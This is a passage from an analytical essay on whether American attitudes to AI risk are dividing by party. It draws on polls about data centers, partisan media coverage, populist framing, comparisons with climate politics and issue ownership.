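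Other answers suggest that views of the technology are dividing too. In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, a 9-point difference that doesn't depend on any one company. There is probably a modest partisan divide over AI itself, and larger or smaller ones over particular companies.

A company's reputation is also not a reliable guide to opinion on AI risk. A Republican may admire OpenAI as a successful American business and still expect it to put people out of work. A Democrat may trust Anthropic because it warns of catastrophe, and so become more worried. To find out how much company loyalties affect views of risk, a pollster could describe the same AI system to everyone, tell half that OpenAI made it and half that Anthropic did, and ask how dangerous it is. The Axios Harris poll came before Trump called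 the warnings a hoax, so Anthropic's narrow gap may have widened since.

### Data centers and their neighbors

Most possible harms from AI are still hard to see, but a data center takes up land and uses a great deal of electricity and often water. Opposition to data centers is strong in both parties and stronger among Democrats.

| Poll (2026) | Opposed to | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
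| New York Times and Siena College | Building data centers to power AI | 75% | 47% | +28 |
| UMass | A data center in the local community | 76% | 52% | +24 |
| CBS News exit poll | A data center in the local community | 87% | 62% | +25 |

The UMass row comes from *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (UMass Poll, 2026), a September survey of 1,000 people. The CBS figures come from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), a review of the election results and the year's polling.

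Reports often describe opposition to local data centers as a rare point of agreement between the parties, and both do lean against them. Only 18% of Republicans in the UMass survey would support a data center in their community. But the party gap in opposition is about as wide as the 24-point gap on whether the risks of AI are very serious. Part of the gap comes from indecision, since 30% of Republicans in the UMass survey neither supported nor opposed a local data center, compared with 17% of Democrats. Among those who took a side, 92% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans were opposed, a gap of about 17 points.

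The local ballots in November were even more lopsided. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests. Lundry's own tracker lists 47 measures in ten states, and opponents won 46 of them. The only exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Persily saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on data centers. This is good evidence that the opposition isn't confined to one party, since measures against data centers could hardly win by such margins in Republican areas without many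 Republican votes.

These places are not representative of the country, however. Many of the measures were on the ballot because residents were already angry about a proposed project or feared one, and towns that would welcome a data center had little reason to hold a vote. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures combined, and 21 were in Ohio.

Opposition to local data centers did not override party loyalty when people voted for candidates. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) found that most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but Republicans who opposed one still mostly voted Republican.

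The issue's effect on votes is uncertain. Lundry describes a survey in which TrueDot.ai asked half of 1,952 registered voters how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". TrueDot.ai first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and followed up only with those who said yes. The figure for that half was 33%.

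Candidates are already trying to use local anger to their party's advantage. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa promised to halt approvals of new data centers and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had also turned against the companies building them. But leaders in both parties had become more critical of data center development. Mills also reports growing skepticism from Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania. If Republicans continue to become more critical, data centers may not become a party issue.

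Saunders expected anger over electricity bills to narrow the party gap by making Republicans more worried about AI. The polls only partly support this. Republicans share the anger, but Democrats are more opposed to data centers in all of these polls, and nobody has shown that Republicans who dislike data centers have become more worried about AI.

### Opposing a building, fearing a catastrophe

People can oppose a data center for reasons unrelated to human extinction. UMass asked respondents to explain their views in their own words and used software to classify the answers. About 28% mentioned the environment or natural resources, 15% land use and local disruption, and 10% bills and costs. Only 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the industry.

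The TrueDot survey found a similar pattern in people's worries about data centers. Higher electricity bills were the most common worry, at 23%, while 15% chose harms from AI. OpenAI paid for the survey and might prefer a finding that people object to their bills rather than to its product, but UMass found even less concern about AI itself. The two surveys differ on bills, perhaps because people are more likely to choose a worry from a list than to think of it themselves.

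Lundry cites a Stockton University poll that asked New Jersey voters about data centers. They split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. An AI system that escaped human control would be just as dangerous to a New Jersey voter if it ran in Nevada, so the extra 25 points of opposition to data centers in their own town must come mostly from local concerns.

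Opposition to a data center is only weak evidence that someone fears an AI catastrophe. Suppose that 40 people in a town of 100 fear one and 60 don't. Of the worried, 32 oppose a new data center, and so do 33 of the others. That makes 65% of the town opposed, the same share as in the UMass survey. But only 49% of the opponents fear a catastrophe, just 9 points more than the 40% in the whole town.

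Attitudes toward data centers and toward AI may still influence each other. Some of Buchanan's focus-group participants apparently wondered whether data centers would increase surveillance, and Persily thought wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings. People who already distrust AI will probably be less willing to put up with a data center's noise and higher bills. A long fight with a developer could also make residents suspicious of the whole industry. Surveying the same residents about AI before and after a local project could separate these effects, which an exit poll can't do.

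Trump's most loyal supporters are more favorable to AI development than to a data center near their homes. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which about 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% favored a pause. When asked about a data center within 10 miles of their home, 40% were opposed and 29% were in favor.

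## Partisan media

In May 2026, a Republican who didn't want a data center nearby could hear Larry Kudlow say on Fox Business, "You're against data centers, you are for China." Or they could watch Tucker Carlson, a former Fox host, ask a developer where the water would come from. How much that choice matters depends on how partisan media affect their audiences.

### Changing minds or carrying cues

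One claim is that partisan outlets change their regular viewers' opinions. Another is that they mostly carry leaders' cues to people who already trust those leaders and would have followed them after hearing the same news elsewhere. Both claims predict that Fox viewers will agree with Republican leaders, and the predictions differ only when an outlet contradicts those leaders. If Carlson criticizes Donald Trump's AI policy and his Republican listeners become more worried about AI, Carlson has changed their minds. A third possibility is that people choose programs they already agree with and the programs don't affect their opinions.

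Most of the evidence that partisan media changed people's minds about climate is correlational. According to Courthouse News, people who watch more Fox News are more likely to disagree with scientists about global warming, even after researchers account for demographics, ideology and how much news people follow. Those controls make it less likely that the link exists only because people who already doubted the scientists chose Fox, but they don't rule it out. Two equally conservative people can differ in how much environmentalists annoy them, and the more annoyed one may prefer Fox.

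Tesler found that political news was linked to conservatives' doubts about climate change but not about evolution. That fits the second claim better if the news carried party cues mainly on climate.

### The Green New Deal

The Green New Deal was a plan to move the United States to clean electricity within ten years and train people for the new jobs. Abel Gustafson and colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed registered voters about it in late 2018. 82% had heard nothing about the plan, but 81% supported it after reading a one-paragraph description. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Edward Markey, both Democrats, introduced it in Congress in February 2019, and Senate Republicans blocked it the next month. The researchers surveyed voters again that spring.

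| Republican voters | Support, December 2018 | Support, April 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | 75% | 64% | −11 |
| Conservatives | 57% | 32% | −25 |
| Watch Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% | −32 |
| Other Republicans | 71% | 56% | −15 |

Most of these figures come from Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?*, and the 54% comes from Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal*. Support among Democrats hardly changed.

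Fox covered the Green New Deal more than the other networks did. In November and December 2018 it ran eight segments on the plan, all negative, while MSNBC ran three, ABC one and CNN none, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in Truthdig's *Report Finds Little Media Interest in ‘Green New Deal’*. In the week before the Senate vote, Fox ran more prime-time segments about it than CNN and MSNBC combined. By April 2019, 38% of conservative Republicans said they had heard "a lot" about the plan, compared with 17% of liberal Democrats. Among Republicans, those who had heard the most about it had the least favorable view of it.

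Still, regular Fox viewers were already 17 points less supportive than other Republicans in December, when hardly anyone knew the plan. Much of that gap probably reflects who watches Fox. By April the gap had doubled to 34 points, which is harder to explain by audience choice alone.

Even if Fox caused all of that growth, it would directly explain less than a third of the Republican decline. Regular viewers made up about 35% of Republicans in April. Weighted by that share, the falls of 32 points among regular viewers and 15 points among other Republicans average about 21 points. Without Fox, the fall would have been 15 points in both groups, so Fox viewing would account for about 6 of the 21 points. Fox may also have influenced other Republicans through friends or online clips, but Republican politicians reached them too.

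Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that Fox viewers may follow politics more closely and could have heard about the plan elsewhere. The second survey also used new respondents, according to Courthouse News, so it can't show that any individual viewer changed their mind. Some Republicans who already disliked the plan may have started watching more Fox.

An experiment gives firmer evidence that the plan's name had become a cue. In early 2021, *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue* (McConnell, 2022) surveyed 1,203 people in rural counties of eleven western states about a package of climate and social policies. Support was 9.1 points lower among respondents who saw the package described as the Green New Deal, and mentioning climate damage in their own region did not undo the effect. Because the name was assigned at random, viewing habits can't explain the result.

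People could have learned from Fox, from politicians or from their neighbors that the Green New Deal was a Democratic proposal. McConnell shows that once they had learned this, three or four words were enough to put some of them off. This is better evidence that media carry cues than that Fox won people over with arguments.

The Green New Deal was a policy, so its closest counterpart in AI is a named bill, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, rather than public opinion about AI risk. A Fox News segment, *Sen Bernie Sanders takes aim at AI with 'Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act'*, covers the bill together with opposition to data centers. Republicans might turn against the bill as quickly as they turned against the Green New Deal and still think superintelligence is dangerous. A version of McConnell's experiment could test this by describing the ban with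 and without its title or sponsor, then asking respondents how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

### Early coverage of AI

Liberal outlets were more critical of AI than conservative ones before most people had used a chatbot. Shaikh and Moran (2022), in *Recognize the bias?*, analyzed 451 articles about facial recognition from 23 American outlets. According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary, left-leaning outlets tended to stress the technology's risks, while right-leaning ones promoted its security benefits and warned of abuse by authoritarian governments abroad.

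Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI may have everything to do with* (2023) describes a second study, which covered AI and algorithms more broadly. Researchers measured the emotional tone of more than 7,500 articles published between May 2019 and May 2021. The liberal outlets, which included The New York Times and The Washington Post, were more negative about AI than the conservative outlets, which included The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post.

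Polls at the time found the opposite, with Republicans more concerned about AI than Democrats. If newspapers had been shaping their readers' general view of AI, Democrats should have been more worried. Most voters don't read these four newspapers, and the effect of coverage could take years to show. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat an outlet's tone as a measure of its audience's opinion.

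The Blaze's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary*, written before the 2024 election, shows the same mismatch within a single article. It reports polling in which Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats about AI's effects on society, but it also accuses a "fearmongering crowd" of using science-fiction stories to win control of the technology and argues that conservatives need AI as a weapon of their own.

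### Conservative outlets in 2026

By mid-2026, prominent conservative hosts disagreed about AI. Media Matters' *Right-wing media figures are split on AI and data centers* collects examples from both sides. Megyn Kelly, a podcaster and former Fox host, was "very worried about AI" and spoke of an existential threat to human life. Matt Walsh of The Daily Wire asked what good winning the race against China would do if it left millions poor and everyone under surveillance. Tucker Carlson and guests on Steve Bannon's *War Room* made similar complaints, often in populist terms. Ben Shapiro, also of The Daily Wire, argued instead that AI would lower prices, and Fox's Greg Gutfeld expected it to create as many jobs as it destroyed.

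Glenn Beck of The Blaze signed at least one open letter calling for limits or regulations on AI, but told listeners in June that opposing data centers was wrong because the alternative was grandchildren living under an all-powerful Chinese AI. So a host's position on data centers does not reliably predict what that host says about AI risk.

Media Matters is a liberal watchdog that looks for conservative disagreement and error, and its collection of quotations doesn't show how common either position is. Measuring that would require counting all AI segments and weighting them by audience, because a skeptical podcaster with a small following can't offset a channel that many more Republicans watch.

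Fox itself has mostly defended AI development, especially on its business channel, though not at first. According to Media Matters' *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat*, the channel sometimes presented local opposition to data centers in 2025 and early 2026 as a matter of water, electricity and zoning. Later it paid more attention to the opponents themselves.

In May 2026 the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed on Fox that China was funding local opponents of a planned data center in Utah. Fox personalities repeated the idea for weeks. On June 26 the host Maria Bartiromo apologized and said Fox knew of no evidence for O'Leary's claim about the people and groups involved. *Right-wing media are fracturing over widespread backlash to data centers* (Berger, 2026) also found dissent at Fox. The Fox Business host Dagen McDowell told viewers that "a lot of the opposition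 is grassroots". On the rival conservative channel Newsmax, Rob Finnerty questioned developers' assurances about water.

Fox also linked opposition to data centers with Democrats. Berger's *Fox personalities blame "far-left activists" and China for driving data center opposition* documents segments in which hosts and guests attacked Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez for proposing a halt to data center construction. The host Stuart Varney called the left's plans for AI "an attack on American success". Viewers who disliked Ocasio-Cortez but had no opinion about data centers could now take an out-party cue from her opposition.

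It's hard to see an effect on Republicans as a whole. In Fox's June poll, 57% of them opposed a data center in their area, and most were still opposed in the UMass and CBS polls that autumn. These polls used different questions and samples, so they can't reveal a small change, but they give no sign that opposition collapsed the way support for the Green New Deal did. In August, Trump's online appeal to let data centers "Reign" frustrated some of his own followers, according to Axios' *Let data reign* (2026).

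### The September dispute in three outlets

When President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax on September 14, conservative outlets relayed his message, but some also reported the warnings.

*Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, led with Trump's attack on Anthropic's Dario Amodei. It also quoted Amodei's call to slow down and the fears of two people who had worked at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The article therefore gave readers both a cue from Trump and a fairly alarming account of the warnings he was dismissing.

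Sundance, who writes the pro-Trump blog The Last Refuge under a pseudonym, took Trump's side more firmly. In *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, Sundance (2026) accused Barack Obama, Elon Musk and Amodei of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. But Sundance also predicted, without offering evidence, that someone would soon use an AI virus to seize control of a major system. A reader who believed all of this would distrust the people warning about AI but still be frightened of it.

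Fox was more reassuring about AI. Two weeks later, *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) described Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain as pushing back against that anger while data centers became a midterm issue.

Tesfaye writes for Salon, a left-leaning site, and the article could serve as a cue for liberals, who learn from it that Fox's hosts are defending AI. The Republican lawmakers who broke with Trump had also spoken to a liberal outlet, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC). Their comments might have reassured worried Republicans that others in their party shared their concerns, but relatively few of those Republicans were likely to be watching.

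### How a divided press could slow sorting

If conservative outlets keep contradicting each other, Republicans should move more slowly towards Trump's view. Suppose every Republican follows one conservative outlet, and every outlet is dismissive and lowers the share of its audience who worry about AI by 6 points a year. The share of Republicans who worry then falls 18 points in three years. If outlets with a third of the audience instead raise worry by 6 points a year, the average fall is 2 points a year, and the same decline takes nine years. A minority of dissenting outlets can therefore slow sorting a great deal, provided that they influence their audiences and talk about AI risk, not just local water supplies.

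Conservatives' worry about extinction hardly changed between 2023 and 2026, which fits this account but also fits the simpler explanation that conservative media had no effect on that worry. Even with a divided conservative press, a party gap could grow if Democrats' views change. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63% of voters were very or extremely worried about AI. That share had risen 7 points in two years, and 13 points among liberals.

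The division could also end quickly. Carlson, Kelly and Shapiro disagree about AI, but a strict bill from Sanders or a Democratic president would give them a common target. Conservative hosts had that kind of target in the Green New Deal from the start.

None of this evidence on AI separates an outlet's influence from what its audience already believed. The content analyses describe articles, not readers. Fox's December report compares voters by party, ideology, age and sex, but not by news source.

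To separate the two, a pollster would have to record Republicans' news habits and then interview the same people before and after an event such as Trump's hoax post. If Fox viewers and Carlson's listeners began equally worried and then moved apart, the outlets would be a plausible cause. A stronger test would be to pay a randomly chosen group of Fox viewers to watch something else for a month.

Even that would not show whether Fox itself persuades viewers or just passes on cues from Republican leaders. To test this, researchers could show viewers a host dismissing AI risk, and show half of them a clip of Trump saying the same thing as well. If the host alone moved opinion nearly as much as the host and Trump together, the case that Fox itself persuades viewers would be much stronger. If opinion moved only when Trump appeared, Fox would matter mainly as a way for Republicans to hear from Trump.

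## Populist framing

Some of the conservative hosts who criticize AI complain that a few rich men are building it at everyone else's expense, as does Senator Bernie Sanders on the left. Anger at elites helped to discredit the people raising the alarm about climate change, but in the AI debate it could discredit the people building the technology, some of whom are also raising the alarm.

### How climate policy became an elite project

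Populists blame elites, and climate policy gave them several possible targets. Scientists study the problem with methods that few other people can check. *The role of populist attitudes in explaining climate change skepticism* (Huber, 2020) points out that diplomats negotiate the response at international conferences, where the public has no say. Governments then pass on the cost through taxes and energy prices. The University of Sussex's *Why is populism so hostile to the climate agenda?* adds that right-wing populists already distrust international institutions, which run much of climate science and policy.

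American politicians put the populist argument more simply. Republicans called the 2009 cap-and-trade bill "cap and tax". Critics of Al Gore publicized the electricity bill for his Tennessee mansion, which made him look like a rich man asking others to make sacrifices. When Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he said voters had elected him to represent "Pittsburgh, not Paris".

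In *Right wing populism and the climate change agenda*, Lockwood (2018) attributes the appeal of this message more to ideology than to the threat climate policy posed to the jobs of people who were already struggling. This ideology combines nationalism, authoritarian values and distrust of elites, and it makes climate policy look like a cosmopolitan scheme. Lockwood finds the economic explanation incomplete because support for right-wing populists extends well beyond people who have lost out economically. Trump's supporters in 2016, for example, had a higher average household income than Hillary Clinton's.

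If Lockwood is right, populist voters' reaction to AI will depend on whom they regard as the elite, not only on job losses.

### Populist attitudes and climate skepticism

Researchers can measure populist attitudes separately from any politician's message. Huber used a survey from April and May 2016 that asked roughly 4,100 British adults whether they agreed with five statements about politicians, elites and the will of the people. On both the left and the right, those with stronger populist attitudes were less likely to believe that humans cause climate change. Populism was a substantial predictor of skepticism, though a weaker one than a person's position on the left-right scale.

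Huber chose Britain because its voters had not split along party lines over climate, so their skepticism was less likely to come from party cues. Huber thought the populist UK Independence Party (UKIP) rarely campaigned on climate, but Lockwood points out that UKIP had opposed climate policies since 2006 and promised in 2015 to repeal Britain's main climate law. Huber accounted for which party people supported, which reduces the possible influence of party cues on the results but may not remove it.

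In a 2019 survey of 1,133 Dutch adults, a one-unit increase in populist attitudes went with about a quarter of a unit more opposition to climate policy, after accounting for left-right position, age, education and gender. The belief that climate scientists' evidence is unreliable accounted for most of this link, and the belief that politicians exploit the issue accounted for a smaller part. Populists were also more likely to think that some people profit from climate policy, but that belief made no significant difference to their opposition.

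So it matters which elites people distrust. Kim, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Populism's Many Faces*, found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 28,363 people in 26 countries. Distrust of academics and hostility to international cooperation went with more climate skepticism, while distrust of business and government leaders went with more concern about the climate. These are correlations, and people may distrust scientists because they dislike what scientists say about the climate.

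Climate advocates can also change their message. UC Law SF's *The Left's Coalition Crisis* (2026) reports that support for climate action rose by nearly 24 points when researchers presented it in terms of working-class values. That is a very large effect for a change of wording, and it would probably shrink in a campaign, where people also hear opposing arguments. But it suggests that climate action doesn't have to sound like an elite project.

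### The populist case against AI

Climate populists on the left distrust the businesses that cause the harm. AI companies are in a similar position, so if the pattern Kim and colleagues found carries over, people who distrust business should worry more about AI. The effect of distrusting scientists is harder to predict because many leading AI researchers work for the companies, and someone who distrusts these researchers could doubt their warnings, their promises or both.

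Some evidence also supports the idea that ordinary people and their leaders see AI differently. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often expected AI to help workers do their jobs, while constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers. Measured differences in the make-up of the two groups did not explain the gap. Politicians in places where earlier automation had been common were more skeptical of AI's economic benefits.

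On the American right, Steve Bannon has told his podcast listeners that a nail salon on Capitol Hill faces more restrictions than AI. In October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. He has also attacked technology companies for hiring skilled workers from abroad. Senator Josh Hawley told a conservative conference in September 2025 that the AI revolution was working against the working man and installing a rich and powerful elite. He and Democratic co-sponsors have proposed letting people sue AI companies over harmful products, banning companion chatbots for minors, and requiring large employers to report jobs lost to AI.

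On the left, Sanders describes AI as a project of billionaires who want to replace workers and keep the savings. In October 2025 he published a Senate staff report estimating that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff produced that number by asking ChatGPT which jobs were at risk, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. Among other remedies, the report proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on company boards.

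Bannon and Sanders agree on the most drastic demand, a ban on superintelligence, which Sanders has a bill to impose. They differ over existing AI. Sanders wants workers to own and control more of it, and most of his remedies are familiar from his campaigns against other industries. Hawley relies more on lawsuits and protections for children. Bannon combines his criticism of AI with economic nationalism and is unlikely to join Sanders in strengthening labor unions or expanding the welfare state.

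Nationalism also divides the right. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) argue that economic nationalists agree on limiting imports but not on limiting automation, because the United States is good at making automation technology and nationalists don't want to weaken a national strength. Politicians who want nationalist votes therefore prefer to talk about jobs moving abroad. The same conflict appears with AI, where a nationalist can distrust Silicon Valley and still want it to beat China.

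Polls can exaggerate how popular the populist message is. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, found that 64% of respondents agreed with a message about AI that described an economy "already rigged for the elite". ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that favors technological development, objects that the poll used this loaded language before measuring people's views and offered a choice between helping workers and enriching companies. The objection is fair, because people who agree with such a message may simply dislike the rich.

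### Safety advocates as the elite

In a rival populist story, the people warning about AI take the role that Gore and the climate scientists once had. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would suit it. Trump told a similar story in posts about a "SICK conspiracy" the following September. In this story, wealthy donors and large companies want rules that only large companies can afford to follow, while ordinary people lose cheap services and construction jobs.

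Some of the facts fit a populist framing. Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire co-founder of Facebook, has funded much of the research and advocacy on AI safety, and the field's best-known institutions are close to elite universities and San Francisco companies. Safety advocates also ask people to make sacrifices now to prevent a harm that most of them cannot see, as climate campaigners did.

This story has a weakness that the climate version lacked. Calling Gore a hypocrite didn't damage oil's reputation, but if Dario Amodei would mislead the public for profit, people also have reason to worry about what his company is building. The blogger Sundance, for example, distrusted Amodei and still feared an AI attack.

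Warnings from insiders can also reach people who have little sympathy for the insiders. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports on a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, mainly in Republican states, in which most respondents supported regulating AI. One respondent wrote, "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves."

### Whom people expect AI to help

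*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, *Public Opinion Quarterly*, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on who expects to win and lose from AI. YouGov interviewed 6,056 people for the study in November 2023, 3,025 in the United States and 3,031 in Canada. Respondents watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that was adopting such technology. They then predicted how it would affect the company's profits, demand for its products, their quality and price, workers' skills, wages, hiring, and inequality between people in the same occupation.

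The researchers sorted people with latent class analysis, which infers hidden groups from answers that tend to occur together. Suppose half of all people expect AI to raise wages and half expect it to improve products. If the two beliefs were unrelated, 25% of people would hold both. If 34% do, one explanation is that there are two equally large groups, one hopeful and one gloomy, and that 80% of the hopeful group and 20% of the gloomy group hold each belief. Within each group the beliefs are unrelated, so 64% of the hopeful group and 4% of the gloomy group hold both, which averages 34%. A person who holds both then has a 94% chance of being in the hopeful group. The method assigns people to groups by probability, and the researchers have to choose the number of groups.

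Borwein and colleagues settled on four, partly because adding more improved the fit less and less.

| Group | Share of respondents | What its members typically expect |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, cuts wages and hiring, lowers quality and raises prices |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI improves workers' skills and products, though prices rise and hiring falls |
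| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference |

These shares combine the two countries. Substituters were more common in Canada, so their share among Americans was somewhat smaller than the combined share. Even the Complementers, the most hopeful group, tended to expect less hiring.

In the United States, Substituters and Skeptics were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Trump in 2020 and less likely to have voted for Biden. In Canada, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to labor unions. Substituters' belief about AI was therefore associated with right-wing voting in the United States and left-wing voting in Canada. Demographics may explain part of the American pattern, since Substituters were more often white and rural, while Complementers were more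 often young, urban and university-educated.

This survey, in which Dolan saw signs of a looming partisan battle, supports the absorption forecast less strongly than it first appears to. In late 2023 the Americans who saw AI as a threat to workers leaned towards Trump, but by 2026 Democrats were the more worried party in most polls. Borwein and colleagues themselves call the partisan direction of AI "far from settled", because the Trump administration has since allied itself with the industry. The survey also asked only about economic effects, and a Complementer who expects AI to make workers better at their jobs may still fear that it will escape human control.

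### Could politicians exploit these beliefs?

Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could use these beliefs to win votes. Their main evidence is that the beliefs correlate with policy preferences. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to favor taxing and regulating AI and reducing immigration, while Complementers were more likely to favor education and retraining. But respondents could choose only three of ten policies, so someone who cared most about immigration might have left out retraining even if they also favored it. Complementers were also more likely to favor restricting trade, so the two groups don't divide neatly into protectionists and everyone else.

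The survey told some respondents about AI's possible benefits for different kinds of workers, and this barely changed their expectations. This could encourage a populist, who needs voters to hold on to their grievances when companies talk about the benefits. However, the survey did not test a politician's appeal.

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers comes closer to a test. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries a candidate's promise to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. The promise came with populist rhetoric, populist and ethno-nationalist rhetoric, or neither. People were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from the other threats. Workers who felt vulnerable to technology found all three kinds of message appealing.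 This suggests that a candidate can win over worried workers and may not need to attack an elite to do it.

Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, also found that people, especially Democrats, preferred AI to offshoring. That experiment was part of the 2023 survey, so the party difference may have changed since then.

Politicians might find it easier to direct the anger elsewhere. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) describes three studies in which the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people how many jobs automation could eliminate. Participants kept their views on immigration and trade, even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger threat. Borwein and colleagues think Republicans could respond to fears about AI by promising to limit immigration, which would spare them a fight with the companies.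 But Zhang's studies predate ChatGPT, and workers who watch a chatbot take over their tasks may be harder to distract.

So far, few voters treat AI as a reason to act. *What the public really thinks about AI* cites a poll in which only 3% of people named anything related to technology as a priority for the government in 2026. In the 2024 experiment, an invented politician's attacks on "tech tycoons" affected policy views, but the effect had disappeared two months later. Retraining, the most popular response to job losses, also gives a populist little to fight about. According to Northeastern University, it was well ahead of the other proposals in the 2023 survey and had support across party lines.

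Together, these studies support a weaker claim than the one Borwein and colleagues make. Politicians have beliefs to appeal to, and some workers will respond, but nobody has shown that such appeals produce a lasting party gap. More evidence may come soon from a new project by Magistro, described in Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. It will track how these beliefs change among Democrats and Republicans through four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months.

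### A split between the parties or within them?

Populism alone predicts a split within each party. Both have voters who distrust billionaires, voters who admire successful companies, and politicians who appeal to one group or the other. On climate, Republicans took up the populist argument and directed it at Democrats. The parties have no such division of roles on AI, because Hawley and Sanders attack the same companies.

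For now, party loyalty seems to influence voters' views of AI more than distrust of elites does. In the Fox News poll of April 2026, most supporters of Trump's MAGA movement liked AI, and they were the most favorable group. If distrust of elites determined how Republicans saw AI, they should have been among the most hostile. People who call themselves MAGA supporters don't necessarily score high on a populism scale, but they have heard more attacks on elites than almost anyone.

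Trump's alliance with the AI industry gives voters in both parties a populist reason to distrust AI. It also gives Democrats a partisan reason to distrust it and Republicans a partisan reason to accept it, so Republicans should be more divided. They were more divided in the Fox poll, where a slim majority of Republicans liked AI and a clearer majority of Democrats disliked it. But when YouGov asked whether the risks are very serious, Democrats split almost evenly, while most Republicans did not call them very serious. Populism may make it harder for Trump to win Republicans over to the industry, even if it doesn't make them fear a catastrophe.

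For now, many voters will find no politician who offers quite what they want. A Substituter who wants less immigration and a tax on AI can agree with Bannon about immigration and with Sanders about the tax.

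## Which party owns the issue of AI

A voter who wants something done about AI also has to decide which party to trust with it. Many Americans had already decided which party to trust on the environment before they heard of global warming.

### How the environment became a Democratic issue

The political scientist John Petrocik set out the theory of issue ownership in a 1996 article on presidential elections. He argued that voters trust a party to "handle" a problem when it seems more committed than the other party to solving it and more likely to succeed. Parties earn this reputation over many years, mostly by working on problems that matter to their own supporters. A party may also gain a temporary advantage, which Petrocik called a lease, if prices soar or a war goes badly under the other party. He argued that candidates gain more by getting people to vote on the issues their party already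 owns than by changing people's minds about an issue.

Polls show such reputations clearly. In July 2026, 43% of Americans agreed with the Republican Party on crime policy and 29% with the Democratic Party, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Democrats led by 14 points on both health care and the environment.

Democrats had a good opportunity to claim the environment as their issue during Ronald Reagan's first term. Reagan chose two critics of regulation, James Watt to run the Interior Department and Anne Gorsuch to run the Environmental Protection Agency. Environmental groups campaigned against both, and the Democratic House held Gorsuch in contempt for withholding documents about toxic waste. Watt and Gorsuch had resigned by the end of 1983, five years before the hot summer that made global warming famous. Republicans still competed for the issue in 1988, when George H. W. Bush promised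 to be "the environmental president" and attacked his Democratic opponent over pollution in Boston Harbor. But by 1992 he was mocking Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for vice president, as "Ozone Man".

Gore had published a best-selling book on the environment that year. He later campaigned on global warming, so many voters heard about it from a Democrat, whose party already had the better reputation on the environment.

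Ownership can't explain the climate split by itself, because the parties' views of global warming still hardly differed in 1997, when Gore had been vice president for more than four years. Trusting the other party less on a problem also doesn't normally lead people to deny that the problem exists. Republicans lead on crime, for example, but Democrats don't deny that crime exists. Ownership probably made later cues easier to interpret, because Republicans already knew that climate action was a Democratic cause by the time of the Kyoto debate in autumn 1997.

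### Polls that disagree about AI

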